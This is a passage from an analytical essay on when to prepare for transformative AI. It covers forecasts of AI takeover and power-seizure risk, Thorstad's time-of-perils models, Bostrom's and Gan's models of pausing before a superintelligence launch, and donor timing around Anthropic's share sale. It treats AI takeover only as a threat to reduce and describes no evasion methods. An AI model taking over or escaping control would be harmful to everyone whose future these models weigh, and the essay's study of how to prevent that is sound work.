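In the first row, for 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country and China a 10% chance. Taylor puts the risk that a tiny group seizes control at 22% under an American lead and 50% under a Chinese one. The total risk is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding this. By 2035, the risk under an American lead falls to 10%, but China's chance of leading rises to 30%, so the chance of avoiding a seizure of control rises only to 80%.

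The future is worth 29% more if transformative AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 54% more on MacAskill's. Suppose someone thinks the two dates are equally likely and could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case. She should focus on 2027 only if she could cut the risk in that case by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely, these thresholds double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

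Both also rate 2035 above 2045, mainly because of China's influence. Forethought calculates a 93% advantage from Taylor's figures, but it uses a product of 0.14 for 2045, whereas the four probabilities multiply to 0.16. Using 0.16, the advantage is about 75%.

These numbers are uncertain. The note attributes the low value of an early arrival mainly to the concentration of power, but the row for that risk accounts for only about a sixth to a fifth of the difference between 2027 and 2035. Nearly all the rest comes from the rows on values and reflection. MacAskill's figures for values partly reflect the danger that power ends up with a group slightly larger than 20. But Taylor calls the estimates in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was especially unsure about reflection.

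Before the exercise, both had expected that the later AI arrived, the better the future would be. Afterwards, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same model on another day, could have put 2027 first. They consider the percentages less important than the general point that a planner who wants to prevent a takeover should also ask how good the future would be if she succeeded.

### Different advice for different people

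Taylor and MacAskill advise researchers and policymakers who already understand the problem and can start at once to focus on short timelines. Such people are scarce if AI comes soon, because nobody has time to train more. They could plausibly achieve the extra 30% to 50% of risk reduction that makes focusing on short timelines worthwhile.

They advise funders to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035. In the early case, money is less scarce than talent, and it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when new organisations have only months to hire. This argument has become stronger for the 2027 case, because 2027 was nearly two years away when the note came out in January and is now about one year away. The argument is weaker for a small donor, who may find a good team that can use £100,000 immediately.

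Other work, such as making coups harder or helping the public to reason well, can improve the future only if AI doesn't take over. Taylor and MacAskill think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if transformative AI arrives later, so they tentatively recommend that people doing this work plan for dates like 2045.

That recommendation depends on how much influence these people would have by then. Many people in AI safety now work at the leading companies or know people who do, and they would have less access to a government project, especially a Chinese one. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 70% with an early arrival and 85% with a late one, the later date would be worth 21% more, but losing a fifth of their influence would more than cancel the gain. Greenblatt said he was most sympathetic to this kind of argument for later dates, though he doubted that so much effort should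 go into improving the future or that such work has more leverage if AI comes late.

### Can long-term work always wait?

Supporters of a focus on early dates often add that being wrong does little harm, because people can still turn to long-term work if the event doesn't come soon, but they can't go back and prepare for a date that has passed. Suppose a team of ten thinks the event is equally likely to come in five years or fifteen. If all ten spend the first five years on the early case, it gets 50 person-years of work. If the event doesn't come then, they have ten years left and can put 100 person-years into the late case, which is twice as much even though they ignored it at first.

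The argument depends on 100 person-years doing as much good in the last ten years as they would spread over fifteen. That may be true of testing AI systems, and the team would know more about them by then. But it isn't true of work that has to happen in sequence, such as a treaty that needs years of research on how to verify it, then negotiation, then ratification. If the treaty takes twelve years, a team that starts with ten years left would miss the deadline by two.

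When the date is uncertain, the cost of waiting depends on how likely the event is to fall in the gap that the delay creates. If a project takes d years and the team waits w years to begin, it loses a fraction of its expected value equal to

(S(d) − S(d + w)) / S(d)

For a twelve-year project that starts five years late, this is the chance that the event comes between years 12 and 17, divided by the chance that it comes after year 12.

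| Forecast | Value lost by starting a twelve-year project five years late |
|---|---|
| Ord's dates | 9% |
| Constant hazard, seven-year median | 39% |
| Bell curve centred on year 14, with a standard deviation of three years | 79% |

On Ord's forecast, waiting does surprisingly little to lower a project's chance of being ready in time. If AI hasn't come within twelve years, it will probably take many more, so a treaty that is ready in year 17 is nearly as likely to be in time as one that is ready in year 12. Somebody who is fairly sure that AI will arrive around 2040 would expect waiting to lower that chance a lot. So a project that needs many years is urgent only if the event it prepares for has a good chance of arriving soon after the earliest date by which people could finish the project.

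Work that compounds is harder to postpone. If a movement grows by 20% a year, starting it five years late leaves it only 40% as large as it would otherwise have been at any later date while growth continues, whatever the forecast. Ord expects, in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, that such growth will level off once the people who are easiest to reach have joined. If the movement would level off before the event even with a late start, the delay reduces its size much less.

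Promising to switch to long-term work later also creates a practical problem. A team may decide to begin that work once an early arrival looks unlikely, but with a constant hazard that moment never comes, so the team always has the same reason to put the work off. A planner who expects the hazard to fall can set a date for the switch, but by then her staff may have spent years becoming experts in something else.

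Forethought points out that work aimed at an early arrival builds a research community that can later turn to other problems. Greenblatt thinks such work generally remains useful if AI comes late, more so than long-term work does if AI comes early. That is a good reason to devote most of the effort to early dates. A small team could still begin the slow work now, since the first stages of something like a treaty may need only a few lawyers and engineers.

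### Hedging and betting

Ord distinguishes hedging against an early arrival from betting on it. Hedging means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for them. People who bet on an early arrival act as though it were certain, and neglect whatever would help if AI came later.

Betting on early arrival can do damage that lasts beyond the early dates. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord worries that companies will sacrifice their principles to please whoever is in government, and that people in AI safety will do the same to please whichever companies are ahead. Those governments and companies may not matter by the late 2030s. If people loudly predict transformative AI by a certain year and it doesn't come, the public may also stop listening to them. Cook found that funders who are wrongly confident in an early date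 spend money that could have grown.

Ord thinks governments hedge too little. A minister who hears that experts don't know when AI will arrive may feel free to assume whichever date is convenient. Ord compares governments to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, because it will have time to finish them if the eruption comes late.

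Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly against early arrival, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it. One reader of *Broad timelines* disagreed, because research on problems other than alignment rarely considers how anyone would solve them if transformative AI came within a few years. Ord isn't sure, since it is hard to know what everybody is working on. Levin argues for more weight on early dates, but suspects that the field's current mix of work may be about right.

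Diminishing returns favour preparing for a mixture of dates, just as they favour dividing effort between years. Suppose 100 people share the forecast in the three-date example, and each doubling of the effort aimed at a date does the same amount of good if the event comes then. They should divide in proportion to the probabilities, with 20 people preparing for 2028, 50 for 2035 and 30 for 2045. If each doubling did three times as much good for 2028 as for the other dates, the split should be about 43, 36 and 21. The number preparing for 2028 would more than double, but most people would still be preparing for later dates.

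If 90 people were already preparing for 2028 and only five for 2035, the next person would do about 15 times as much good by joining the five, even if the early date counted triple. So two people with the same forecast can both be right to prepare for different dates, and Greenblatt's advice that most people should focus on short timelines is compatible with some people focusing on longer ones. He and Ord disagree about how many people should do each.

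An individual usually can't copy the mixture in her own career. Someone who gave a fifth of her week to testing, half to a training programme and the rest to a treaty would probably do all three badly. Ord thinks she should specialise, and that the community should make sure somebody covers each plausible date. People who can achieve something now should carry on, while those with a rare chance to build an institution, or to reach a senior post in ten years, shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd similarly contrasts a senior government official, who can influence her government's response if AI arrives in 2028, with a new graduate, who may have barely started her first job by then.

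Fear of regret can push people towards the wrong specialism, whether that is near-term or long-term work. Ord describes people who avoid long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made years of their work useless. In 2015, when few people thought AI was close, Cotton-Barratt expected the opposite. If someone prepares for an early arrival that has a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, it will later look as though the chance had always been zero and she had wasted her time. Starting the long project or preparing for the early arrival could still have been right given what people knew at the time.

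## What if the work can change the hazard or move the date?

When planners discount for a hazard, they assume they can't change it. Models of how fast to spend a budget only partly relax this assumption, because in these models the funder can raise the chance that AI goes well but can't change when it arrives. Much of the work on AI risk aims either to make a catastrophe less likely or to delay transformative AI, and the value of each has to be calculated differently.

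### Halving a risk that never goes away

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski of work that makes extinction less likely. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, q, and every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − q)^i, so the future is worth

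v(1 − q) + v(1 − q)² + v(1 − q)³ + … = v(1 − q)/q

At a risk of 10% a century, which is close to Stern's 0.1% a year, the future is worth nine centuries, and at 1% a century it is worth 99.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction x and leaves all later risks alone. It raises the chance of getting through this century by xq. Getting through is worth v for this century plus v(1 − q)/q for the rest, which comes to v/q. The project therefore adds

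xq × v/q = xv

and q has dropped out. The table shows this for a project that halves the risk.

| | q = 10% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future without the project | 9v | 99v |
| Value with this century's risk halved | 9.5v | 99.5v |
| Gain | 0.5v | 0.5v |

If a project removes a fixed fraction of the risk, a larger risk gives it more to remove but also shortens the future that survivors can expect, and the two effects cancel. If the project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a larger risk makes it less valuable. Removing one point adds 0.1v when the risk is 10% and v when it is 1%. Thorstad concludes that, on this model, people who think the risk is high have no extra reason to work on it.

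Reducing risk is worth more if the future keeps improving, but the gain is still modest for a pessimist who thinks the risk is high. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, halving this century's risk adds 5v when the risk is 10% and 50v when it is 1%. Halving the risk in every century would add 10v at a risk of 10%, but Thorstad finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today will still be protecting people in the very distant future.

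The model also gives little reason to hurry. With a constant 10% risk per century, halving the next century's risk is worth 0.45v today, compared with 0.5v for halving this century's. If a planner could make her work just a ninth more effective by spending a century building capacity, waiting would be as good as acting now.

### A danger that ends

Suppose instead that the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% in every century after that. Surviving this century now means an expected thousand centuries, including this one. Halving the 10% risk raises the chance of survival by five percentage points, which adds 0.05 × 1,000v, or 50v. Halving the next century's risk would still add only 0.45v. Halving the risk now is therefore worth about a hundred times as much as halving it a century later, so the case for urgency depends on the danger being temporary.

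Halving a risk is now worth more when the risk is larger, as most people would expect. Halving a 1% risk this century would add 5v, a tenth as much as halving a 10% risk.

If the danger lasts N centuries, the gain is

xv[1 − (1 − q)^N] + xq(1 − q)^(N−1) × (value of the future once the danger is over)

The second term is usually the important one, and it shrinks as N grows, because people who survive this century still have to survive the later ones. The next table shows the gain from halving a 10% risk for this century only.

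| How long the 10% risk lasts | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 5v | 50v |
| 5 centuries | 3.5v | 33v |
| 10 centuries | 2.2v | 20v |
| 20 centuries | 1.1v | 7v |
| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.8v |

Pessimism about the dangerous period strengthens the case for safety work only up to a point. The second term is largest when q is 1/N, so if the danger lasts five centuries, the work becomes more valuable as the risk rises to 20% a century and less valuable beyond that. Thorstad's later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces those odds every day for a year. The first person should put a lot of effort into staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time.

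### Will the danger end?

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has become powerful faster than it has become wise. Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. Greater unity between nations, for example, would make governments care about more people. But several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's population, so unity could make their governments care about at most twenty times as many people. Thorstad thinks the argument needs a much larger effect.

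Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered pandemics blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can push one towards it. The result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

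Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at only one in ten thousand this century, out of a total of one in six. Settlement would give little protection against a hostile superintelligence, because one that had taken over the Earth could easily reach Mars.

The most relevant reply for AI is that AI might itself end the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage the risks. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* but sets it aside as too complicated for the paper. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. In that case transformative AI would bring the worst of the danger and then end it, perhaps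 within decades. This is possible, but it requires more than surviving the arrival of AI. The risk could stay high if many groups end up with very powerful systems and some use them to build weapons.

However, a planner can value this work highly without being convinced that the risk will fall. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to the risk falling to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance to it staying at 10% for ever. Halving this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 50v + 0.9 × 0.5v, or about 5.5v, which is eleven times its value if she were sure that Thorstad was right. As in Weitzman's result, the case with the lowest hazard contributes most of the expected value, even though she knows very little about it.

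Even the constant-risk model can justify a good deal of safety work. If the population stays at eight billion, a century contains 800 billion years of life. Removing one-millionth of this century's risk is then worth 800,000 years of life, which at £10 million would cost only £12.50 per year. Removing one-trillionth, Thorstad's example, is worth less than one year. He is therefore arguing against people who think that almost any reduction in the risk outweighs everything else. He accepts that the benefit to people alive today may be enough to justify some of the work.

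### How long should people wait for a safer launch?

Bostrom treats the launch date of superintelligence as a choice. He counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting approach. These people have about forty years left on average, which he represents by a constant death rate, m₀, of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. He assumes that a successful launch improves medicine so much that everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, m₁, or about 1 in 1,400 a year, and that a failed launch kills everyone.

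If people had to choose between launching today and never launching, they would maximise their expected years of life by accepting any risk of failure below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. But they can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. The hazard of waiting is that they may die of old age or disease first, and someone who dies in 2035 gets nothing from a safe launch in 2036.

Let P be the risk of failure at launch and a the continuous yearly rate at which safety work lowers it. A year of further waiting cuts the risk by about aP. It also gives each person a chance m₀ of dying before a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. In return she gets a year of ordinary life, which is worth a fraction m₁ of the 1,400 years at stake. The best moment to launch is when the gain equals the net cost:

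aP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁, so P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + a)

If the risk is already below this level, people should launch at once. The table starts from a 50% risk of failure. The last column adds a pure time preference, δ, of 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches (δ = 0) | Best delay (δ = 0) | Best delay (δ = 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | 142 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | 29 years |
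| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1 year | 1 year |

With no time preference, moderate progress in reducing the risk supports the longest delay. If the risk falls by 1% a year, waiting reduces it too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If it falls by 90% a year, a short wait makes the launch about as safe as it needs to be. At 10% a year, waiting keeps reducing the risk by a useful amount for many years.

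### Why impatience can mean waiting longer

In most of the earlier examples, a higher δ was a reason to act sooner. In Bostrom's model it is a reason to launch later, because the prize consists mostly of years in the distant future, while a failed launch costs people the years just ahead. At a δ of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 33 years of immediate life, and the ordinary forty years are worth 18. The highest risk that people should accept in a choice between now and never falls from 97% to 44%. When they can wait, δ joins the bottom of the formula:

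P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + δ + a)

so they should hold out for a lower risk. This has most effect when safety work is slow, and it overturns the pattern in the table. With a δ of 3% and a starting risk of 50%, the slowest progress supports the longest delay. With a starting risk of 20%, though, people should still launch immediately if progress is very slow.

The effect reverses if a successful launch would also make life much better. Suppose each year afterwards is ten times as good as a year now, the starting risk is 50% and the risk falls by 10% a year. The best delay is then about nine years with no time preference and four years with a time preference (δ) of 3%, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

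The old and the young also have conflicting interests, which the average doesn't show. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and people have no time preference, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects to live another sixty should want to wait nearly thirteen years. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have less time to wait.

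### What the model leaves out

Most critics object to counting only people who are alive now. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that the model leaves out both future generations and what living people want, since many care about the future of humanity and would refuse a large risk of extinction in return for a very long life. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a gamble. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one reader pointed out that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim hope of immortality, and humanity might well have died out as a result.

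Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks it is worth working out because it may form part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. This may describe governments fairly, but it doesn't show that they are right. A government that mostly serves its present citizens might also still think extinction much worse than the deaths of those citizens.

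Suppose a planner cares only about whether humanity reaches a safe and very long future. For her, the hazard of waiting is the chance that some other catastrophe destroys humanity first, rather than the chance that a particular person dies. If that hazard is 0.1% a year, the risk from launching starts at 50%, and safety work lowers that risk by 10% a year, then under the formula she should wait about 38 years, until the risk is below 1%. Bostrom's people would launch after nine years, at a risk of 19%. Both figures assume that a successful launch removes nearly all the later danger. If it didn't, the planner would have less reason to launch at all, so Thorstad's question matters here too.

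Another objection is that death may not be the worst outcome. Some readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* feared that AI would obey a few powerful people who would dominate or torment everyone else forever. Another reader asked why the paper compares superintelligence with ordinary ageing and not with medical research that might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom tests lower death rates and agrees that progress in such medicine would justify a longer wait. But he does not estimate how likely that progress is, and it could change the answer for young people a great deal.

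### Should a pause come early or late?

In a second model, Bostrom allows the speed of safety work to vary. He assumes it is moderate until someone builds AI capable enough to launch, very fast for the next few months, when researchers can examine the actual system, and slower again once they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, where the AI is five years away and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the AI exists. If people could also speed up its development, they should, and even with the pause the launch would come about eleven months earlier than if they had done neither.

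Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, looks more closely at the last stretch, from the automated coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Gan takes from the AI Futures Project the judgements that this would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. A month's pause is worth roughly

learning rate × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

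The learning rate is the share of all later hazard that a month of safety research removes, and the standing hazard is the monthly danger from AI that already exists. The hazard still ahead is the sum of the monthly hazards. It starts at 1.386, which corresponds to a total probability of 75%, since 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. With a learning rate of 0.086 and a standing hazard of 0.002, the first month of delay removes a net 0.117 from that sum. After about sixteen months, a pause does more harm than good, because the existing AI is already dangerous and little later hazard remains for new research to reduce.

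A twelve-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Gan also makes assumptions that favour waiting, namely that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. Under these assumptions, the best pause begins after nine months and leaves a risk of 27%, only three percentage points below the 30% for a pause at the start.

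The two models disagree less than they seem to, because Gan's period starts at a point that Bostrom's model already treats as late. Neither supports pausing many years before the dangerous systems exist. Gan's figures count only the danger during the final period, and nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. This uncertainty matters a lot for how safe a pause would make people, but it hardly affects the decision to pause at the start of the period, because pausing is so safe then that the research could be about fifty times less productive than assumed without the pause doing more harm than good.

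### A year of delay or a year of preparation?

Preparation improves what one team has done by the time AI arrives, while delay gives every team more time. Suppose the risk of catastrophe when AI arrives is 20%, and a year of work by the whole AI safety field lowers it by a tenth, to 18%. A team that makes up 1% of the field (about eleven people in 2025) can expect its year of preparation to lower the risk by 1% of those two percentage points, or 0.02 points.

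If the team could delay AI by a year, the whole field would remove another two points. Subtracting about 0.08 points for the chance of some other catastrophe in the extra year leaves 1.92, or 96 times what the team could achieve by preparing. It should therefore work for delay if it has more than about a 1% chance of winning a year that would not otherwise have happened. In general, delay is the better choice when

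chance of winning the delay × net gain from the delay > the team's share × the field's yearly gain

Someone who counts only people now alive would need the team to have a much better chance, more than 40%. About 2.5% of those people would die during the extra year, which cancels nearly all the benefit of delay and leaves 0.05 points. If the risk started at 50%, however, a year of delay would be worth 3.7 points even on this view, and a 1.4% chance would be enough. People who disagree about future generations can therefore agree about delay if they think the danger is great.

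Delay is useful only if people use the extra time to reduce the risk. If the risk is 20%, a planner who cares about humanity's survival should want a year of delay only if the field lowers the risk by more than 0.4% a year. For a planner who cares about people now alive, the threshold is just under 10%. A team that is far more productive than the rest of the field, or that has no contact with anyone who could slow AI down, should also work on preparation rather than delay.

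Attempts to buy time can also go wrong. Bostrom lists pauses that come too early and discredit later ones, research that moves to less careful developers, and better chips that pile up during a pause and make the next advance more sudden. Suppose the team has a 3% chance of gaining a year, but also a 1% chance of driving the work to developers who would raise the risk from 20% to 24%. The chance of gaining a year lowers the expected risk by 0.058 percentage points, and the chance of driving the work away raises it by 0.04. The net reduction of 0.018 points is slightly less than the team would achieve by preparing.

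A delay also gives slow projects more time to finish. On Ord's dates, a year's delay would raise the chance that a five-year project is ready before transformative AI from 79% to 84%. Slow projects can also make a delay possible. An agreement to pause needs inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is idle, officials who understand what they are reading and lawyers who have already drafted the terms. If nobody trains these people in advance, a government that decides on a year's delay may have no way to bring it about.

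## How do other people's plans change the answer?

Most of the calculations so far are for a donor who is the only funder of her cause. Usually other people fund the same work, and their reactions can undo her plan. If she holds back £50,000 because she thinks the field is spending too fast, a larger funder may notice the gap and spend £50,000 more than planned this year.

In Wiblin, Lempel and Harris's *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…* (2020), an 80,000 Hours interview, the economist Philip Trammell argues that a donor should save everything if she thinks the funders of her cause are together spending too fast, and spend everything if she thinks they are spending too slowly. He considers the common practice of giving a fixed share of income each year almost certainly wrong, unless other funders offset whatever she does, in which case her timing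 hardly matters.

### Two funders and one project

Trammell builds this reasoning into a model of funders who care about the same public good but have different rates of pure time preference. In the simplest settings, the more patient funders spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later.

Suppose that a foundation has £120,000 and a donor has £80,000. Both want to support the same research institute, which can use money now or in ten years. Doubling its budget does the same amount of good in either period, so the curvature η is 1. The donor has no pure time preference, while the foundation counts the later period for only a third as much as the present, which corresponds to a δ of 11% a year. Money earns nothing in the meantime. (A return would enlarge the later budget, but with η at 1 it wouldn't change either plan.)

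| | Institute's budget now | Budget in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's ideal division | £150,000 | £50,000 |
| The donor's ideal division | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Each divides its own money and ignores the other | £130,000 | £70,000 |
| Each responds to the other | £120,000 | £80,000 |

If they ignore each other, the foundation spends £90,000 now and the donor spends £40,000. The donor then sees that the institute will have much more now than later, so she moves £30,000 of her money to the later period. The foundation sees that the later period is well supplied and brings forward the £30,000 it was saving. The donor then moves her last £10,000 to the later period. At that point the foundation pays for all the early work and the donor for all the later work, and neither can gain by changing plans. The donor leaves the institute's present work to the foundation because the foundation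 will certainly pay for it, though her accounts alone might suggest that she doesn't care about that work.

The result is different if one funder is much richer. Suppose the foundation has £190,000 and the donor £10,000. If she saves her money, the foundation spends £150,000 now and £40,000 later. If she gives it now, the foundation spends £140,000 now and £50,000 later. Either way, the institute gets £150,000 now and £50,000 later. A small donor whose cause has one dominant, attentive funder should probably spend little time deciding when to give.

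Over a long period, however, a small patient fund can matter a great deal, because an impatient funder eventually has little left. Trammell finds that the relative gain from acting patiently typically grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the money falls to zero. Suppose a foundation with £100 million spends 10% of its fund every year, earns 5% and does not adjust its spending in response to other funders. Its spending falls from a rate of £10 million a year to £1.4 million a year after forty years. If the donor gave her £1 million in the first year, she would raise that year's budget by a tenth. If she instead invested it at 5%, she would have £7.4 million in year forty, enough to raise that year's budget to more than six times what it would otherwise be.

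With no hazard, waiting would do about twenty times as much good as giving now. A hazard of 1% a year lowers that to thirteen times. But if the median time until the event is seven years, waiting would do less than 40% as much good as giving now.

### The advantage of spending first

Trammell also finds that less patient funders have a "first-mover advantage", because they can spend their money early and rely on patient funders to cover what they have neglected. Adding a third period to the example shows this. Suppose the institute can use money now, in ten years and in twenty years. The foundation has £200,000 and gives each period a third of the weight of the one before, while the donor has £100,000 and gives all three equal weight.

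If they have to fix their plans at the same time, the foundation spends £180,000 now and £20,000 in ten years. The donor adds £40,000 in ten years and spends £60,000 in twenty, so the budgets are £180,000, £60,000 and £60,000. If the donor can instead wait to see what the foundation does, the foundation should spend all £200,000 now, because it knows that she won't leave the middle period empty. She then divides her money equally between the two later periods, and the budgets become £200,000, £50,000 and £50,000. Spending the money commits the foundation without a threat or a contract, because it can't take the money back.

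In 1994, the economist Hal Varian found a similar advantage for people who contribute to a public good one after another. Gächter explains that the first person to move may give nothing and leave the others to provide the good. Trammell's impatient funder does give money, but leaves other people to pay for the future.

A patient funder can pay an impatient one to wait. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) finds that a patient funder often does best to invest everything until she is rich enough to subsidise later spending by others. In the interview, he suggests a pledge to match whatever other funders spend on a cause in, say, twenty years.

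In the two-period example, the donor could promise to add £4 in ten years for every £1 that the foundation keeps until then, up to £20,000 of the foundation's money. The foundation would keep exactly £20,000, and the institute would get £100,000 in each period, as the donor wanted. This works only if the foundation believes that she would withhold her £80,000 if it kept nothing. She would still want to support the institute in ten years, so the foundation might spend everything now and expect her to give anyway. She would need to make her promise binding, perhaps by naming another charity to receive any unmatched money.

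People in a laboratory take turns in much the same way. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv had players with different discount rates repeat a coordination game. Even a small difference in patience made coordination failures significantly rarer, because players could use the difference to tell whose turn came first. When the difference was large, impatient players often got the higher payoffs at first and patient players got them later.

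### When funders disagree about the date

The foundation in these examples might have no pure time preference. If it thinks the hazard is 11% a year, it gives the institute a one in three chance of reaching year ten before the event makes its work useless, so it counts the later period a third as much as the present. If the donor thinks the event can't happen within ten years, the foundation and the donor will divide the periods between them as before, even though they want the same things.

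But they can now improve their plans by talking. Suppose the foundation has £140,000 and the donor £60,000. If each acts on its own forecast, the institute gets £140,000 now and £60,000 later, because the funder with the shorter forecast has more money. If they compare their evidence and agree to give the two forecasts equal weight, they will put the chance of reaching year ten at two-thirds. Both will then want the institute to get £120,000 now and £80,000 later, so the foundation will save £20,000 of its money for later. If they had differed only in pure time preference, comparing evidence would not have changed their plans.

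Beliefs can also change without discussion, as events confirm or refute them. Wiblin and colleagues asked Trammell how likely he was to decide within five years that donors should have been saving less, and he said perhaps one in three. He also agreed that anyone who expected transformative AI soon had an important and brief chance to spend money well.

A funder can misuse this openness to evidence. An impatient foundation that wants the donor to spend sooner could try to persuade her that the event is near. She should be more careful with a forecast from anyone who would want the money spent early anyway. The same applies to a charity that has raised an endowment and now argues that transformative AI is decades away.

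Two people who still disagree can trade through a loan. The one who expects the event to make money useless borrows now and repays with interest if the event doesn't come. An ordinary bet would suit her badly, because she gains nothing from winning money after the event. Suppose she wants to borrow £20,000 for ten years and thinks there is a one in three chance that the event won't have happened by then. If a pound does as much good then as now, she should be willing to repay up to £60,000. A lender who is sure that the event won't come, and who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, needs only about £33,000. If they agree on £45,000, the lender expects to earn 8.4% a year, and both think they have made a good deal.

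*We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety policy and field-building, recommends trades of this kind. One donor could give to AI safety now in return for another's promise to support a different cause later, and Anthropic's employees could borrow against their future giving. These trades work only if the borrower will have money later and will keep the promise. A loan between the foundation and the donor in the first example would achieve nothing, since neither has more money coming and both support the same institute.

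### Should donors give before the newcomers arrive?

A donor may also need to consider funders who haven't started giving yet. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), jefftk considered drawing on savings to give more that year. The reason was that many Anthropic employees had ideas about charity close to those of the effective altruism movement and would become rich if the company went public.

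Suppose that other people will give $1 million to a donor's favourite cause this year and $10 million next year, and that she has $200,000 to give. Once she has given $100,000 this year, her second $100,000 would add 9% to this year's funding but only 1% to next year's. With η at 1, that second $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good this year. If returns diminish more slowly, with η at 0.5, it still does about three times as much.

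She doesn't need to be confident that the newcomers will come. Suppose funding might rise tenfold next year and will otherwise stay level. With η at 1 and a return of 5%, a small gift does more good this year than next if the chance of that rise is greater than about 5%. The advantage shrinks if many other donors reason the same way and give earlier too. If they raised this year's total to $3 million, a small gift would do about three times as much good this year as next, instead of ten times.

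Trammell considered an influx of donors in the 2020 interview and gave it little weight. He supposed a two-thirds chance that new money would make a long-term fund worthless, which would cut the fund's expected value to a third. That is a small reduction for a fund that might grow more than a hundredfold in a century. The influx matters more to donors whose plans cover years rather than centuries. Over ten years, 5% growth multiplies the fund by only 1.6, so the same risk would leave its expected value at about half that of giving at once.

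The Anthropic money is no longer hypothetical. A prediction market cited by jefftk put the median date of the share sale at June 2027, and people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion. The company sold its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of giving:

| Source | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
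|---|---|---|
| A fund owned by the company | $74 billion | No timetable for grants |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding; the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |

The values rise and fall with the share price, and the first two fell by $12 billion within days of the sale. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to work on AI risk. If 5% of the first two sources went to AI safety over five years, that would be about $1.4 billion a year, compared with the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving was on course to commit in 2026. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes a wider estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year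 to intended giving, but it reports the historian Benjamin Soskis's view that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The delay matters a lot to someone who expects the event very soon. At a hazard of 61% a year, there is nearly a one in four chance that the event will come before most employees are free to sell, and about a 44% chance that it will come before the last restrictions on the founders end. In those cases, only people who already have money can pay for preparation. At the expert panel's hazard of 1.7% a year, both chances are below 2%, and the only reason to give early is that much more money is coming.

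Previous waves of donors have been slow to arrive. In the discussion of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, one commenter had expected far more donors after the 2023 public statement on extinction risk from AI, but thought they hadn't really appeared. Another replied that the collapse of FTX had hidden much of the growth, and offered to bet on there being a lot more money within two years.

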